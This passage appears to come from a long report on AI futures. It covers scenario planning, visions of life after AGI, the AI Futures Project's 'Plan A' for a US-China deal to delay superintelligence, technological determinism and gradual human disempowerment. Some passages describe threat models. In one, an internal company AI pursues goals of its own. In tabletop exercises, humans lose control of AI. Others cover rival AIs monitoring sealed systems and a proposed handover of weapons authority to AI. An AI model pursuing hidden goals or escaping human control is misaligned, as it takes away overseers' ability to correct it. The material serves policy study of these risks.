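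The group's best example comes from drafting its own scenario about what the US government should do. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. It then realised that each side would need a way to check that the other had paused, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. So the group added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it. It also changed its priorities for the present, because having the technology ready in time for a treaty would mean starting work well in advance. Somebody arguing for a pause in general terms could easily have missed this timing problem.

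A proposal can also fail because the critic tested it against the wrong scenario. The AI Futures Project imagines a company in 2027 whose most advanced AI, used only inside the company, may be pursuing goals of its own, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law making AI companies liable for harm does little good there, because the company fears losing the race more than a lawsuit. But a supporter of the law may worry mainly about criminals misusing AI. In that scenario the courts would still be working, and the law might help a lot. The group accepts this, and says the debate then shifts to which scenario is more plausible. It also accepts that a law can be worth having even if it solves only part of the problem.

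One reader objected to asking whether everyone in a scenario is following their interests, because some leaders act on ego or whim. The objection has some force, since it is optimistic to assume that every president will behave sensibly. Writers can address this by writing one version in which a leader has a bad temper and checking whether the policy still works.

A policy can pass the test and still be bad. The group compares the test to requiring a blueprint from a construction firm that bids for a contract. A client would be foolish to hire a firm that couldn't supply one, but a blueprint alone isn't enough reason to hire a firm.

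### Whether the exercises improve decisions

People who argue that scenarios help planners usually cite Shell. By Wack's account, scenarios prepared the company for the 1973 oil crisis, and in 1981 it sold its surplus oil while other companies were stockpiling, shortly before prices collapsed. But this is one company's experience, told by the man who ran the planning, and nobody knows what Shell would have done without him. Companies misled by their scenarios are also less likely to publish articles about it.

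Other accounts suggest that a good story is not enough to make a scenario useful for decisions. Most companies that write scenarios find it difficult to base real decisions on them, according to the business magazine strategy+business. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) reports that Shell's later scenarios, though perhaps less brilliant, had much more influence because senior leaders took charge of them. Shell also had to train its staff and redesign its whole planning system, so some of the benefit may have come from the better planning system rather than the scenarios.

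The British government's experience is even harder to interpret. The Government Office for Science reports wide use of its first set of scenarios and regular demand for them, but this shows only that officials like the scenarios, not that they made better policy with them. The AI Futures Project can at least point to a recommendation that changed, and Wack counted the decision centres that acted. Both are evidence that scenarios influenced people, but that influence may have been bad. A stronger test would be to give scenarios to a random half of the teams facing similar decisions and compare the results some years later. This would be slow, and governments rarely face the same decision often enough to do it.

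The evidence that stories distort judgement is better controlled, but it comes from much simpler material. Tversky and Kahneman's analysts read a single sentence, whereas Shell's managers argued about their scenarios for months. Carroll's students each imagined only one candidate winning. Imagining both outcomes might have given them more balanced expectations, though the experiment didn't test this. If so, that would be a reason to give officials several contrasting scenarios instead of one.

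### Setting priorities without probabilities

Neither the Government Office for Science nor the Centre for Future Generations says how likely its scenarios are. A critic can fairly object that this leaves officials unable to set priorities. A department that can fund only one programme has to decide whether to prepare for Slow Burn or for Take-Off, and a list of scenarios without likelihoods doesn't help it choose.

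The Centre for Future Generations considered adding likelihoods to its scenarios but left them out because it wanted readers to take each one seriously instead of asking which was most probable. If a report gives one scenario 40% and four others 15% each, busy officials may read only the first and plan for it, even though it has a 60% chance of being wrong. The press did something similar with *AI 2027* when it treated the authors' most likely year as a prediction. Lempert and colleagues add that where the evidence allows a wide range of probabilities, each side in a political dispute will choose the ones that support what it already wanted.

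However, leaving out probabilities doesn't prevent anchoring. Someone who reads one vivid story may well give it more weight than its authors would. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a scenario has to follow a single path and doesn't show which parts its authors are confident about. It calls anchoring on one story perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario, and recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds.

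Officials still end up weighing the scenarios, even without stated probabilities. When the health department dropped the two scenarios with slow progress, it acted as if they were unlikely or needed no preparation. The Government Office for Science expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, whereas in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete. The office therefore judges Open Frontier less likely than not, at least in this respect, and readers could question that judgement more easily if the office had given a number.

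A better solution is to attach probabilities to broad outcomes rather than whole stories. Percentages for the five British scenarios would not mean much, because the office says the real future will mix elements of all of them and could move from one to another. But its three levels of AI capability hardly overlap, so a forecaster could give them, say, 25%, 50% and 25%. Officials could then read the stories to learn what each level might be like, without having to believe any story in detail.

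People who can't agree even on those numbers can work out which probabilities would make each policy the best choice. If progress will either slow or take off, then in the table of policies for job losses, waiting is better than automatic support only if a slowdown is more than five times as likely as a take-off. Starting support now is better than automatic support only if a take-off is more than one and a half times as likely as a slowdown. Automatic support is therefore the best choice for anyone who puts the chance of a take-off between about 17% and 60%. Lempert and colleagues similarly suggest asking how far the assumed probabilities would have to change before the conclusion changed.

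This calculation works because income support has little effect on whether AI takes off. A treaty or a large public investment in AI might change the odds of a take-off. For such decisions, Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how their timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. An official considering a treaty would need each forecaster to estimate at least the chance of a take-off if the states sign and the chance if they don't.

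## Descriptions of a future worth aiming for

People who plan for advanced AI disagree about whether they need a picture of where society should end up. Utopians describe the ideal society and work towards it. Piecemeal reformers work without such a picture and deal with the worst current problem, then the next. The philosopher Will MacAskill recommends aiming for a waystation, a good position from which people could later choose where to go.

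### Utopia, protopia and viatopia

In Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), people work six hours a day and may mostly follow whatever religion they like, which still sounds appealing, but they also keep slaves. In Forethought's essay *Viatopia*, MacAskill expects any utopia designed today to look as bad to later generations as most past ones look to us. That seems slightly too harsh, since parts of More's book have lasted well, but a reader in 1516 had no reliable way to tell which parts would.

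Karl Popper, who denied that anyone could predict the course of history, also opposed planning for an ideal society. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he recommended "piecemeal engineering", which means finding and fighting the most urgent evils. People can agree that a famine is terrible even if they disagree about what a perfect life would be. If a government reforms one institution at a time, people can see when a reform has gone wrong and reverse it. Rebuilding a whole society takes so long that the planners may change their minds about the goal before they finish. Popper thought it would also need strong rule by a few people, who would find it hard to listen to complaints. The technology writer Kevin Kelly later coined the word "protopia" for a society that gets slightly better each year without reaching a final state.

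MacAskill likes much about this approach but thinks it will fail during the transition to superintelligence, because many huge problems will come at once and planners will need some way to decide which matter most. He Instead proposes aiming for viatopia, an intermediate state that would leave society well placed to reach a near-best future without deciding in advance what that future is, much as a teenager with no career in mind can still get a good education.

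To say what the higher ground would be, MacAskill borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Societies might have primary goods too, and MacAskill suggests five:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and similar conflicts
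- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise public debate so that better arguments win over time. It would need to be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. MacAskill calls the list provisional. He and Toby Ord had earlier proposed one version of viatopia, the "long reflection", a period safe from catastrophe in which people work out what a good life is before committing to anything permanent.

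### Faster cures or more safety

MacAskill's example of a hard choice is whether to speed AI up, to cure diseases and create abundance as soon as possible, or to slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and coordination. A government might, for example, have to choose between letting AI companies go at full speed and delaying superintelligence by ten years.

Whether a utopian favors developing AI quickly or waiting depends on their utopia. Someone whose ideal is a world without disease has a reason to hurry, while someone whose ideal is a self-governing people has a reason to wait until it is clear that AI won't take self-government away. Each reaches a definite answer only by assuming that their own ideal is the right one, which is what they disagree about.

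A follower of Popper could support delaying superintelligence without any picture of the future to aim for. Popper favoured small steps because he wanted reforms that people could watch and undo, and nobody could undo the release of a superintelligence that had taken control. His piecemeal engineering can still seem to favour speed, because cancer kills about ten million people a year and superintelligence has not killed anyone. MacAskill makes roughly this complaint when he warns that protopians might grab short-term wins to the detriment of the long term.

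Viatopia does not clearly favour either speed or delay. Going faster would bring abundance and knowledge sooner, while a delay would lower the risk of catastrophe and allow time for coordination, and MacAskill gives no rate at which to trade one for the other. His emphasis on keeping options open does favour caution, because extinction ends every option, while a cure delayed by ten years still arrives. But the delay is irreversible for people who die before the cure comes.

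The government would also have to decide how large the risk of human extinction is and whether to count people who might live in later centuries. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that AI at full speed would prevent 20 million deaths a year. A ten-year delay would then mean 200 million more deaths, equal to 2.5% of the roughly eight billion people alive. Someone who counts only people alive today should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. If they think the whole risk is 1%, the delay cannot be worth it. Someone who also counts future people should accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

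All of these people could sincerely want viatopia. The idea rules out some policies, such as racing ahead to impose one group's values on everyone, but it doesn't settle this choice. To choose, they would still have to judge how likely disaster is and how much future people count, and they already disagreed about both.

### Why perfect societies sound unpleasant

Supporters of viatopia don't have to describe the final destination, which helps because such descriptions usually put people off. Holden Karnofsky argued in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021) that they tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because conflict makes a story interesting, and a society without serious problems has little of it. They sound homogeneous because an author who describes daily life has to describe a particular way of living, so a reader who hates communal dinners imagines having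 to attend them. The author could say instead that everyone lives as they please, but that leaves hardly anything to describe. They sound alien because a society much better than ours would probably be very different from it, and most people are fond of much of what they already have.

Disasters are easier to describe than futures worth aiming for. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey, points out that nearly all value systems condemn extinction and mass suffering, but people disagree widely about what it means to flourish.

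In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom examined the problem that as technology improved the world, people would have less practical need to do anything, and eventually none. If machines did all the paid work, people could spend their time exercising, gardening and bringing up children. But sufficiently advanced technology could take over the useful part of those activities too. A pill could make someone as fit as a year at the gym would, and a robot might be a more patient parent than any human.

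Bostrom thinks such lives could still have value. People could enjoy themselves, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also invent purposes, as golfers do when they agree to use clubs even though carrying the ball to the hole would be quicker. Some purposes would survive because they depend on who fulfils them. If a friend wants you at her wedding, a robot can't go in your place. This is a good defence of life without necessary work, but a nurse who is proud of keeping patients alive may not find invented purposes much consolation.

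In his essays on "fun theory", Eliezer Yudkowsky tries to work out what a utopia would have to contain for people to want to live in it. His answer includes challenge, novelty, genuine effort and real stakes. Real stakes mean that people can fail at something that matters, so a society with them would still have serious problems.

### Keeping to near and familiar gains

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoided most of these difficulties in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by writing mainly about the first five to ten years after powerful AI, and about gains that people already want. He thought AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into that period. This progress might prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150 years. The essay also explains that this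 would take years rather than days because experiments on cells and animals can only run so fast, and clinical trials and regulators add further delay.

Almost everyone agrees that a cure for Alzheimer's would be good, and readers could eventually check whether it had come. Amodei's essay is much less definite about work. He suggests that people can find meaning in activities even if they aren't the best in the world at them, and concedes that the present economic system may eventually stop making sense, but he doesn't say what should replace it.

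*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds that most leaders of AI companies describe success this way, as cured diseases, clean energy and less work. Its author welcomes those gains but thinks they leave the hard questions open. People want some things because others lack them, and abundance doesn't create more of those. Only one family can have the best view in town, however rich everybody becomes. A world in which AI cures cancer and changes nothing else is probably unstable, because somebody will push the technology further. People would also still have to decide who governs. Amodei did address that question, by proposing that a coalition of democracies secure the lead in AI and share the benefits with countries that cooperate. That part of his essay is far more disputable than the part about cures.

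### Destinations, processes and the missing transition

The survey sorts more ambitious visions into five groups, which overlap and which people can combine.

| Vision | Main idea | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Everyone becomes so rich that cooperation pays better than conflict. | What prevents a last scramble for power before the riches arrive? |
| Liberal pluralism | Groups live by their own values, and anyone may leave. | Who protects the right to leave? |
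| Waypoints, including viatopia | People keep their options open until they know more. | Who decides when they know enough? |
| Cosmic bargain | Humans accept a limited share of the universe from far more powerful AI. | Why would the AI keep its promise? |
| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. | How could anyone check the answer? |

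Some of these visions specify a destination and others specify a process. A cosmic bargain is a destination because it divides up the universe once and for all. Liberal pluralism is a process because it protects people's freedom to try different ways of living and leaves open which ones they will choose. A destination has to be right from the start, whereas a process can succeed even if it leads to a society that would astonish its founders, provided that society can still correct its mistakes.

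Choosing a process doesn't remove every risk of choosing wrongly, though. A right to leave does little unless some authority can enforce it against the most powerful AI, and nobody can leave the reach of that authority. A rule against permanent arrangements has to be hard to change, which brings back some of the danger of lock-in. The long reflection has a similar problem, because making the world safe enough for it may require irreversible decisions about global government and the use of AI, which are among the decisions people were supposed to reflect on first.

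The survey's other main finding is that most visions describe a stable world but skip the transition years, when AI is advancing quickly, institutions for handling it are unfinished, and it is unsettled who will hold power. Those years will largely determine which future people get, and people alive now could influence them.

### A deal to delay superintelligence

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to describe a good future together with the steps that would lead to it. Even Nate Soares, who would prefer to shut down advanced AI development, called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. Lawfare describes it as an example of scenario scrutiny. The plan takes one large liberty. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains on Astral Codex Ten that in the plan the American government makes only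 good decisions, while all other countries follow their own interests, even when that means trying to thwart the United States.

In the story, AI dominates the American election of 2028. The new president could race ahead, accept a few months' delay while staying in front of China, sabotage Chinese AI, shut the technology down or make a deal. The president makes a deal. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo reduces it to four principles:

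- **Buy time.** Governments forbid companies to let AI research accelerate itself into an intelligence explosion.
- **Publish the research.** Companies reveal how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private.
- **Spread the technology.** Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so no one has a monopoly.
- **Keep it reversible.** If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the computing power built since it began, so that nobody can use it to race even faster.

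The United States and China don't trust each other, so each has to be able to check what the other is doing. New AI chips are fairly easy to control because only a few firms can design or make advanced ones. Inspectors trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Each country then moves its chips to sites that the other's inspectors can enter. To make the deal reversible, the United States builds new data centres in places like Mongolia, and China builds them in places like Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its homeland.

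Companies stop training new models for about six months in 2029 while engineers install the monitoring equipment. In the early 2030s, the two governments jointly raise a limit on AI capability. Development pauses again in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. Companies keep these systems in sealed data centres, where AIs from rival firms and countries monitor them, and have them work on making a superintelligence safe. If they haven't succeeded by 2040, the pause can continue.

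Alexander gives several reasons not to plan a fifty-year delay from the start. Arms agreements tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could become dangerous after a decade or more. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, inspectors can no longer find every place where someone might be training one. Meanwhile, people remain exposed to dangers that AI might help reduce, including pandemics and nuclear war.

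### The economy and work before 2040

The slowdown in Plan A would still be the fastest economic change in history. The economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, according to 80,000 Hours, and governments later limit growth to one doubling a year, partly to prevent another arms race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage within a decade. Governments also confine the fastest growth to special zones that all the parties monitor, because a laboratory that can cure cancer might also be able to make a new plague.

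In the AI Futures Project's scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37. A "citizen's dividend" replaces lost wages, starting at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. This 64-fold rise in two years is far more than economic growth could supply. The scenario ties the dividend to the supply of computing power, so the figure depends heavily on how one converts computing power into dollars. A family could afford nearly anything that robots can make, but it's hard to know what else $1.6 million would mean to them.

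Kokotajlo expects people to be very comfortable materially, in new homes built by robots, but finds social changes hard to predict. Political parties might dissolve and re-form around questions nobody argues about today, and AI systems might invent some of the new ideologies. Humans would still think at their usual speed, so Kokotajlo expects social change to lag well behind technical change, though it would still seem very fast to people at the time. People in the story have an income without work, but the story includes much less about whether they would have a sense of purpose, which was Bostrom's worry.

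The AI Futures Project has tested the deal in about ten tabletop exercises, which went much better on average than the roughly ninety that began with a race. But the exercises testing the deal all began after the United States and China had informally agreed to try something like Plan A, so the players skipped what may be the hardest part. Some still ended badly. In one, the players limited computing power without making research public, learned little about safety in the following years, and then lost control of AI after a new American administration lifted the limits. In another, researchers made AI safe and the American president used it to become a dictator.

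Kokotajlo and his coauthors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks the plan would still carry about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. On those figures, the chance that the world both follows the plan and avoids total catastrophe is about 4–17%. They still recommend the plan because they think the alternatives are worse.

### Politics, nationalisation and the missing audience

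The story depends on American and Chinese leaders agreeing that superintelligence is coming and is dangerous. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that leaders would think this way by 2028, and pointed out that the story never has the American government take over the AI companies. The commenter thought a takeover quite likely because the companies are unpopular, the government already has legal powers it could use, the candidate with the simplest promise may win an election about AI, and the country has taken drastic measures before, as when it banned alcohol. The commenter also argued that leaders would have no reason to sign a treaty with China unless they thought superintelligence was dangerous enough to need one, and that leaders who thought so would hardly leave it in private hands.

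Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, said the plan would nationalise the companies in all but name. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project answers that it doesn't propose nationalisation, and that open research would make it harder for a government to bully companies because the public could see the evidence behind its decisions. One reader of the reply still thought the plan sounded like de facto nationalisation. The reply also doesn't refute the commenter's point, because a takeover could happen even if nobody recommended it. If it did, the companies that are meant to check one another's power would all answer to the same president.

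Krier objects more broadly that a small elite would decide which research to allow and how much computing power the world may have, and that the plan leaves too little room for trial and error. The AI Futures Project replies that each country would regulate its own companies, that governments would use tradable permits where possible, and that ten extra years would allow far more trial and error than a race. In the discussion that followed, one author conceded that the plan involves governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to do it badly.

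Opinions also differ on whether China would sign. Alexander argues that China is behind and would welcome an enforced tie. But Kokotajlo says the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout, so the two countries would be tied in what their AI systems can do but not in how many they can run. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, cites critics who think China would never accept permanent second place and America would never give up first. Mowshowitz answers that many agreements looked impossible until the parties signed them, which is true, but many others that looked impossible were never signed.

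Many of these disputes stem from a disagreement about how AI will develop. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would side with the critics if AI were going to develop like other technologies, and would be closer to the AI Futures Project if superintelligence were coming by 2030. He doesn't know which is the case. People who share his uncertainty can't judge the plan by its politics alone, because the same restrictions would be a serious loss of freedom if AI develops like other technologies but perhaps well worth accepting if superintelligence is that close.

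Some critics think the plan is too mild. Soares doubts that people working with AI on its safety would heed the warning signs and stop. Another critic, in a forum discussion with the AI Futures Project, wanted governments to restrict the sharing of AI research, arguing that someone might otherwise discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo was open to stricter measures if they had political support, but worried that secrecy would leave the public less able to judge the risks. He has also said he would move towards a complete shutdown if convinced that such agreements could last for decades.

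It isn't obvious who the intended readers are. Officials are unlikely to have time for a long story with more than a dozen supplements, and Charlie Bullock, whom Mowshowitz quotes, joked about opening his next draft bill with a novella set in Victorian London. The material on how to divide up the galaxies was moved out of the main text for fear of putting policymakers off. Officials do sometimes read such work; Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios. Kokotajlo answers that it is still good to recommend what would help, even to an audience that probably won't listen. Alexander adds that governments in a crisis reach for whatever plausible plan is ready, and he wants people to ask whether any other proposal leads somewhere at least as good.

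Readers also have trouble telling which parts of the story are advice. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, called its method "selective optimism". Kokotajlo says that the main recommendations are advice and everything else predicts what would follow from them, but admits that the authors could have made this clearer and that some parts mix the two. For example, foreigners receive a smaller dividend than Americans. The authors expect that to happen, but would prefer equal payments in the long run.

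Kokotajlo has changed his mind about one of the steps. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, partly because negotiations may take too long. In July, his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, before the deal in the story begins. By November, his group expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. If that is right, a president who takes office in 2029 would inherit a very different situation from the one in the story.

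### Whether people would still decide anything

Plan A ends with a "handover". Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that AI systems are safe, governments give those systems the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Alexander explains that elected or party leaders would still make everyday policy, but the AI would refuse if somebody staged a coup and ordered a nuclear attack. The danger by then would come from people, who might break the deal or start a war.

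In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) objects that even the hopeful visions of life after AGI leave little room for people to determine their own future. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large company. This person didn't want humanity to lose power permanently to a benevolent AI, but the only alternative they could see once superintelligence exists was that everybody dies. Teslo found that many people there regard such a loss of power as one of the better possibilities. She asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under its rule, and when most of humanity agreed to any of this. She also sees no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another once AI did all the work.

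The handover in Plan A is narrower than the one Teslo fears most, because humans keep control of ordinary government. It may be hard to keep government separate from control of the weapons. After a disputed election, two candidates might both claim to be president, and an AI with final authority over the weapons would have to decide whose orders counted. Alexander would also defer to the AI systems on when to build superintelligence, and wait until 2100 if they advised it. According to Mowshowitz, both Ngo and the plan's authors would have preferred a slower handover than the one in the story. Kokotajlo has wondered whether to leave the ending out because it alarmed so many readers. But he thinks they are right to be alarmed, and hopes they will work out what they would like instead.

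The survey of positive visions also describes one without a handover, in which developers build tools that help people understand and decide, rather than AI agents that act on their own. Its supporters think making one's own decisions is part of living well, so people would lose something important even if a perfectly well-meaning AI decided for them. This vision answers Teslo's objection directly, but it only works if nobody gains a decisive advantage by building agents anyway, and companies already sell such agents.

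A referendum before the handover would partly address Teslo's concern about consent. It would not help people born afterwards unless they could reverse the decision, and a government that had given up control of its weapons might be unable to regain it.

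## Whether the long-run future can be chosen

A treaty to delay superintelligence, or a referendum before AI gets control of nuclear weapons, is worth designing only if people can affect what happens. There are serious reasons to doubt that they can. Technology may arrive whatever anyone decides, institutions may change in ways nobody chose, and later events may undo even a successful decision long before 2500.

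### The stream and the valley floor

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water's arrival at the bottom. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%.

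They begin with the order in which technologies appear. People couldn't build telescopes before they learned to grind lenses, or light houses with electricity before they could generate it. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so people discover the "tech tree" rather than design it.

Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. Societies that had no contact also developed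 in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigated fields, street grids, currency and a standing army, after more than 10,000 years of separate development.

The other half of the argument is that anyone who abstains from a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages falls behind competitors who adopt it. Barnett and colleagues use this to argue against the hope that companies will build AI tools that assist workers instead of agents that replace them. A vacuum cleaner helps one person clean one room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They conclude that agents will outcompete tools in nearly every job, so the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it.

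Simultaneous invention is good evidence that history rarely depends on one inventor. Without Bell, people would still have had telephones. But Hall and Héroult, who independently invented the same process for making aluminium, both lived in societies that wanted cheap aluminium and let people sell it. We can therefore learn little from their case about what happens when a society doesn't want a technology. Lists of inventions also leave out the technologies that nobody developed.

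Some badly needed inventions also took a long time. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. People had noticed similar effects of moulds and plants many times in the thousands of years before Fleming.

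Even if the Aztecs and the Spaniards were climbing the same tech tree, it mattered enormously to the Aztecs that the Spaniards had climbed further by 1519. Barnett and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but their Aztec example also supports it. The Spaniards had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs lacked. Two years after Cortés landed, he and his local allies had captured the Aztec capital.

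### What people have declined to build

Grace, who also led the large survey of AI researchers, argues that people often hold back valuable technologies over safety or ethical concerns. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The researchers who first combined DNA from different organisms set up a moratorium on their own work, and lasting guidelines followed. Hardly anyone pursues human genetic modification, even though it might make a country more competitive, and a scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

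Barnett and colleagues anticipate some of these cases. They think countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do the same job for nearly the same price. They accept human cloning as a counterexample, but a weak one, because it has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think the proper test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them.

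None of the cases is a close match for AI, and the mismatches don't all favour the same side.

| Case | What happened | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Countries have refrained for about a generation. | A clone takes some 20 years to grow up, while an AI model can earn money on the day of its release. |
| Strep A vaccines | The US banned human trials for decades. | No rival power stood to gain much by going first. |
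| Nuclear power | Some countries built far less than they could have. | Other fuels can replace uranium, but nothing obvious can replace superintelligence. |
| Strong encryption | US restrictions collapsed within five years. | Encryption runs on any computer, while training a leading AI model takes huge numbers of scarce chips. |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them, and most others never built any. | Bombs don't bring in revenue. |

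I think the nuclear case is the most informative, and it poses a problem for both sides. Restraint did not stop nuclear weapons from being built, but far fewer countries have them than could have built them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

Grace has another argument that doesn't depend on analogies. If a kind of AI would probably destroy whoever built it, people have no economic incentive to build it, just as they have none to build a machine that spreads caviar on roads. They would build it only by mistake, or because they cared more about a chance of success than about the danger. This is right, but it leaves out how likely a mistake becomes when many people can try. Suppose ten companies judge the danger independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its system is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Restraint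 in AI would therefore need some way to stop the most optimistic company.

### When, in what order and under whose control

Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and deny only that they can forgo it entirely. So the ten-year delay in *AI 2040* is compatible with their view of where technology eventually leads. Grace complains that people often treat a temporary delay as worthless, when what matters is how long it lasts.

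The order of inventions can matter as much as their dates. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago rejects total determinism and defends "differential technology development", which means speeding up some technologies relative to others. For instance, a government could fund better ways of detecting new viruses before AI makes it easy to design them. Both technologies might arrive eventually whatever the government did, but it would be much better to have the detectors a few years before the designer viruses than a few years after. The extra time helps only if people use it to prepare, which is one reason *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports serious efforts at restraint but opposes abandoning technical safety research to pursue them.

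Control over the future is a separate matter. Around the start of the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues arranged to keep nuclear research out of the journals so that it would not help Germany. They could hardly have kept nuclear fission secret for a century, but they didn't need to, because they were worried about who would have a bomb first.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a response to the essay by Barnett and colleagues, accepts that the way a society produces things largely determines what it is like, but objects that they give hardly any argument for their claim that full automation will turn out well. East and West Germans lived differently in 1970 despite having broadly the same technologies. Even if machines one day do nearly every job, people could own those machines in equal shares, or one family could own them all.

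### Institutions that stop needing people

The pressure that Barnett and colleagues welcome could also leave humans with no say in their own affairs, even if nobody intends it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to do the work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

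Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Someone can buy one because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyer is paid for work that somebody else needs. By their figures, about 60% of American output had gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending made up around 70% of GDP, so most of the economy consisted of people making things for other people.

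Suppose one insurance company has its staff check every claim, which takes two days, while a rival lets AI settle claims in two minutes. Customers move to the rival, so the first company must automate or close. Once most employers have faced the same choice, households earn less from work and companies have less reason to cater to them. The government now gets most of its taxes from AI companies, so it loses little revenue if schools decline. No one voted for this outcome, and each manager had a sensible reason for each decision.

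Binder made a similar point about taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues add that human officials and police officers can refuse an order, and that even a dictator needs enough of them to obey. An automated police force would remove that check, and might predict protests and stop them before they start. Like Binder, they point to states that live on oil revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture is more speculative. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined every community that adopted it tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another, an idea could spread without benefiting anyone. They see a small early example in "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models,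 and some models from other companies now imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to rescue a failing one can move the problem elsewhere. If wages collapse, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The citizen's dividend in *AI 2040* has this weakness. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain rich but have less and less influence. In the worse one, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

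The mechanism convincingly explains why governments and companies might care less about people, but institutions don't serve people only because they need their labour. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies treat them rather well because they vote. Norway has lived partly on oil money for half a century and is still a democracy, helped by having been one before it found the oil. Neither example is fully reassuring, because most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and the police and soldiers who would have to uphold an election result are human. But both examples suggest that it matters which institutions a country has when the need for labour starts to fall.

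*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes a different assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. Progress depends on investors, power stations and chip factories, which all need a functioning society. If unemployment brought down governments or bankrupted AI companies' customers, development might stall well before people lost all influence. Such disruption would be a harmful way to avoid disempowerment, but the possibility makes a steady loss of human influence less certain.

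### Who gains from calling it inevitable

Some people may also gain more control over the future by claiming that nobody can choose it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan accuses technology companies of manufacturing a sense of inevitability. He writes that when their leaders say progress can't be stopped, they mean "you can't stop us".

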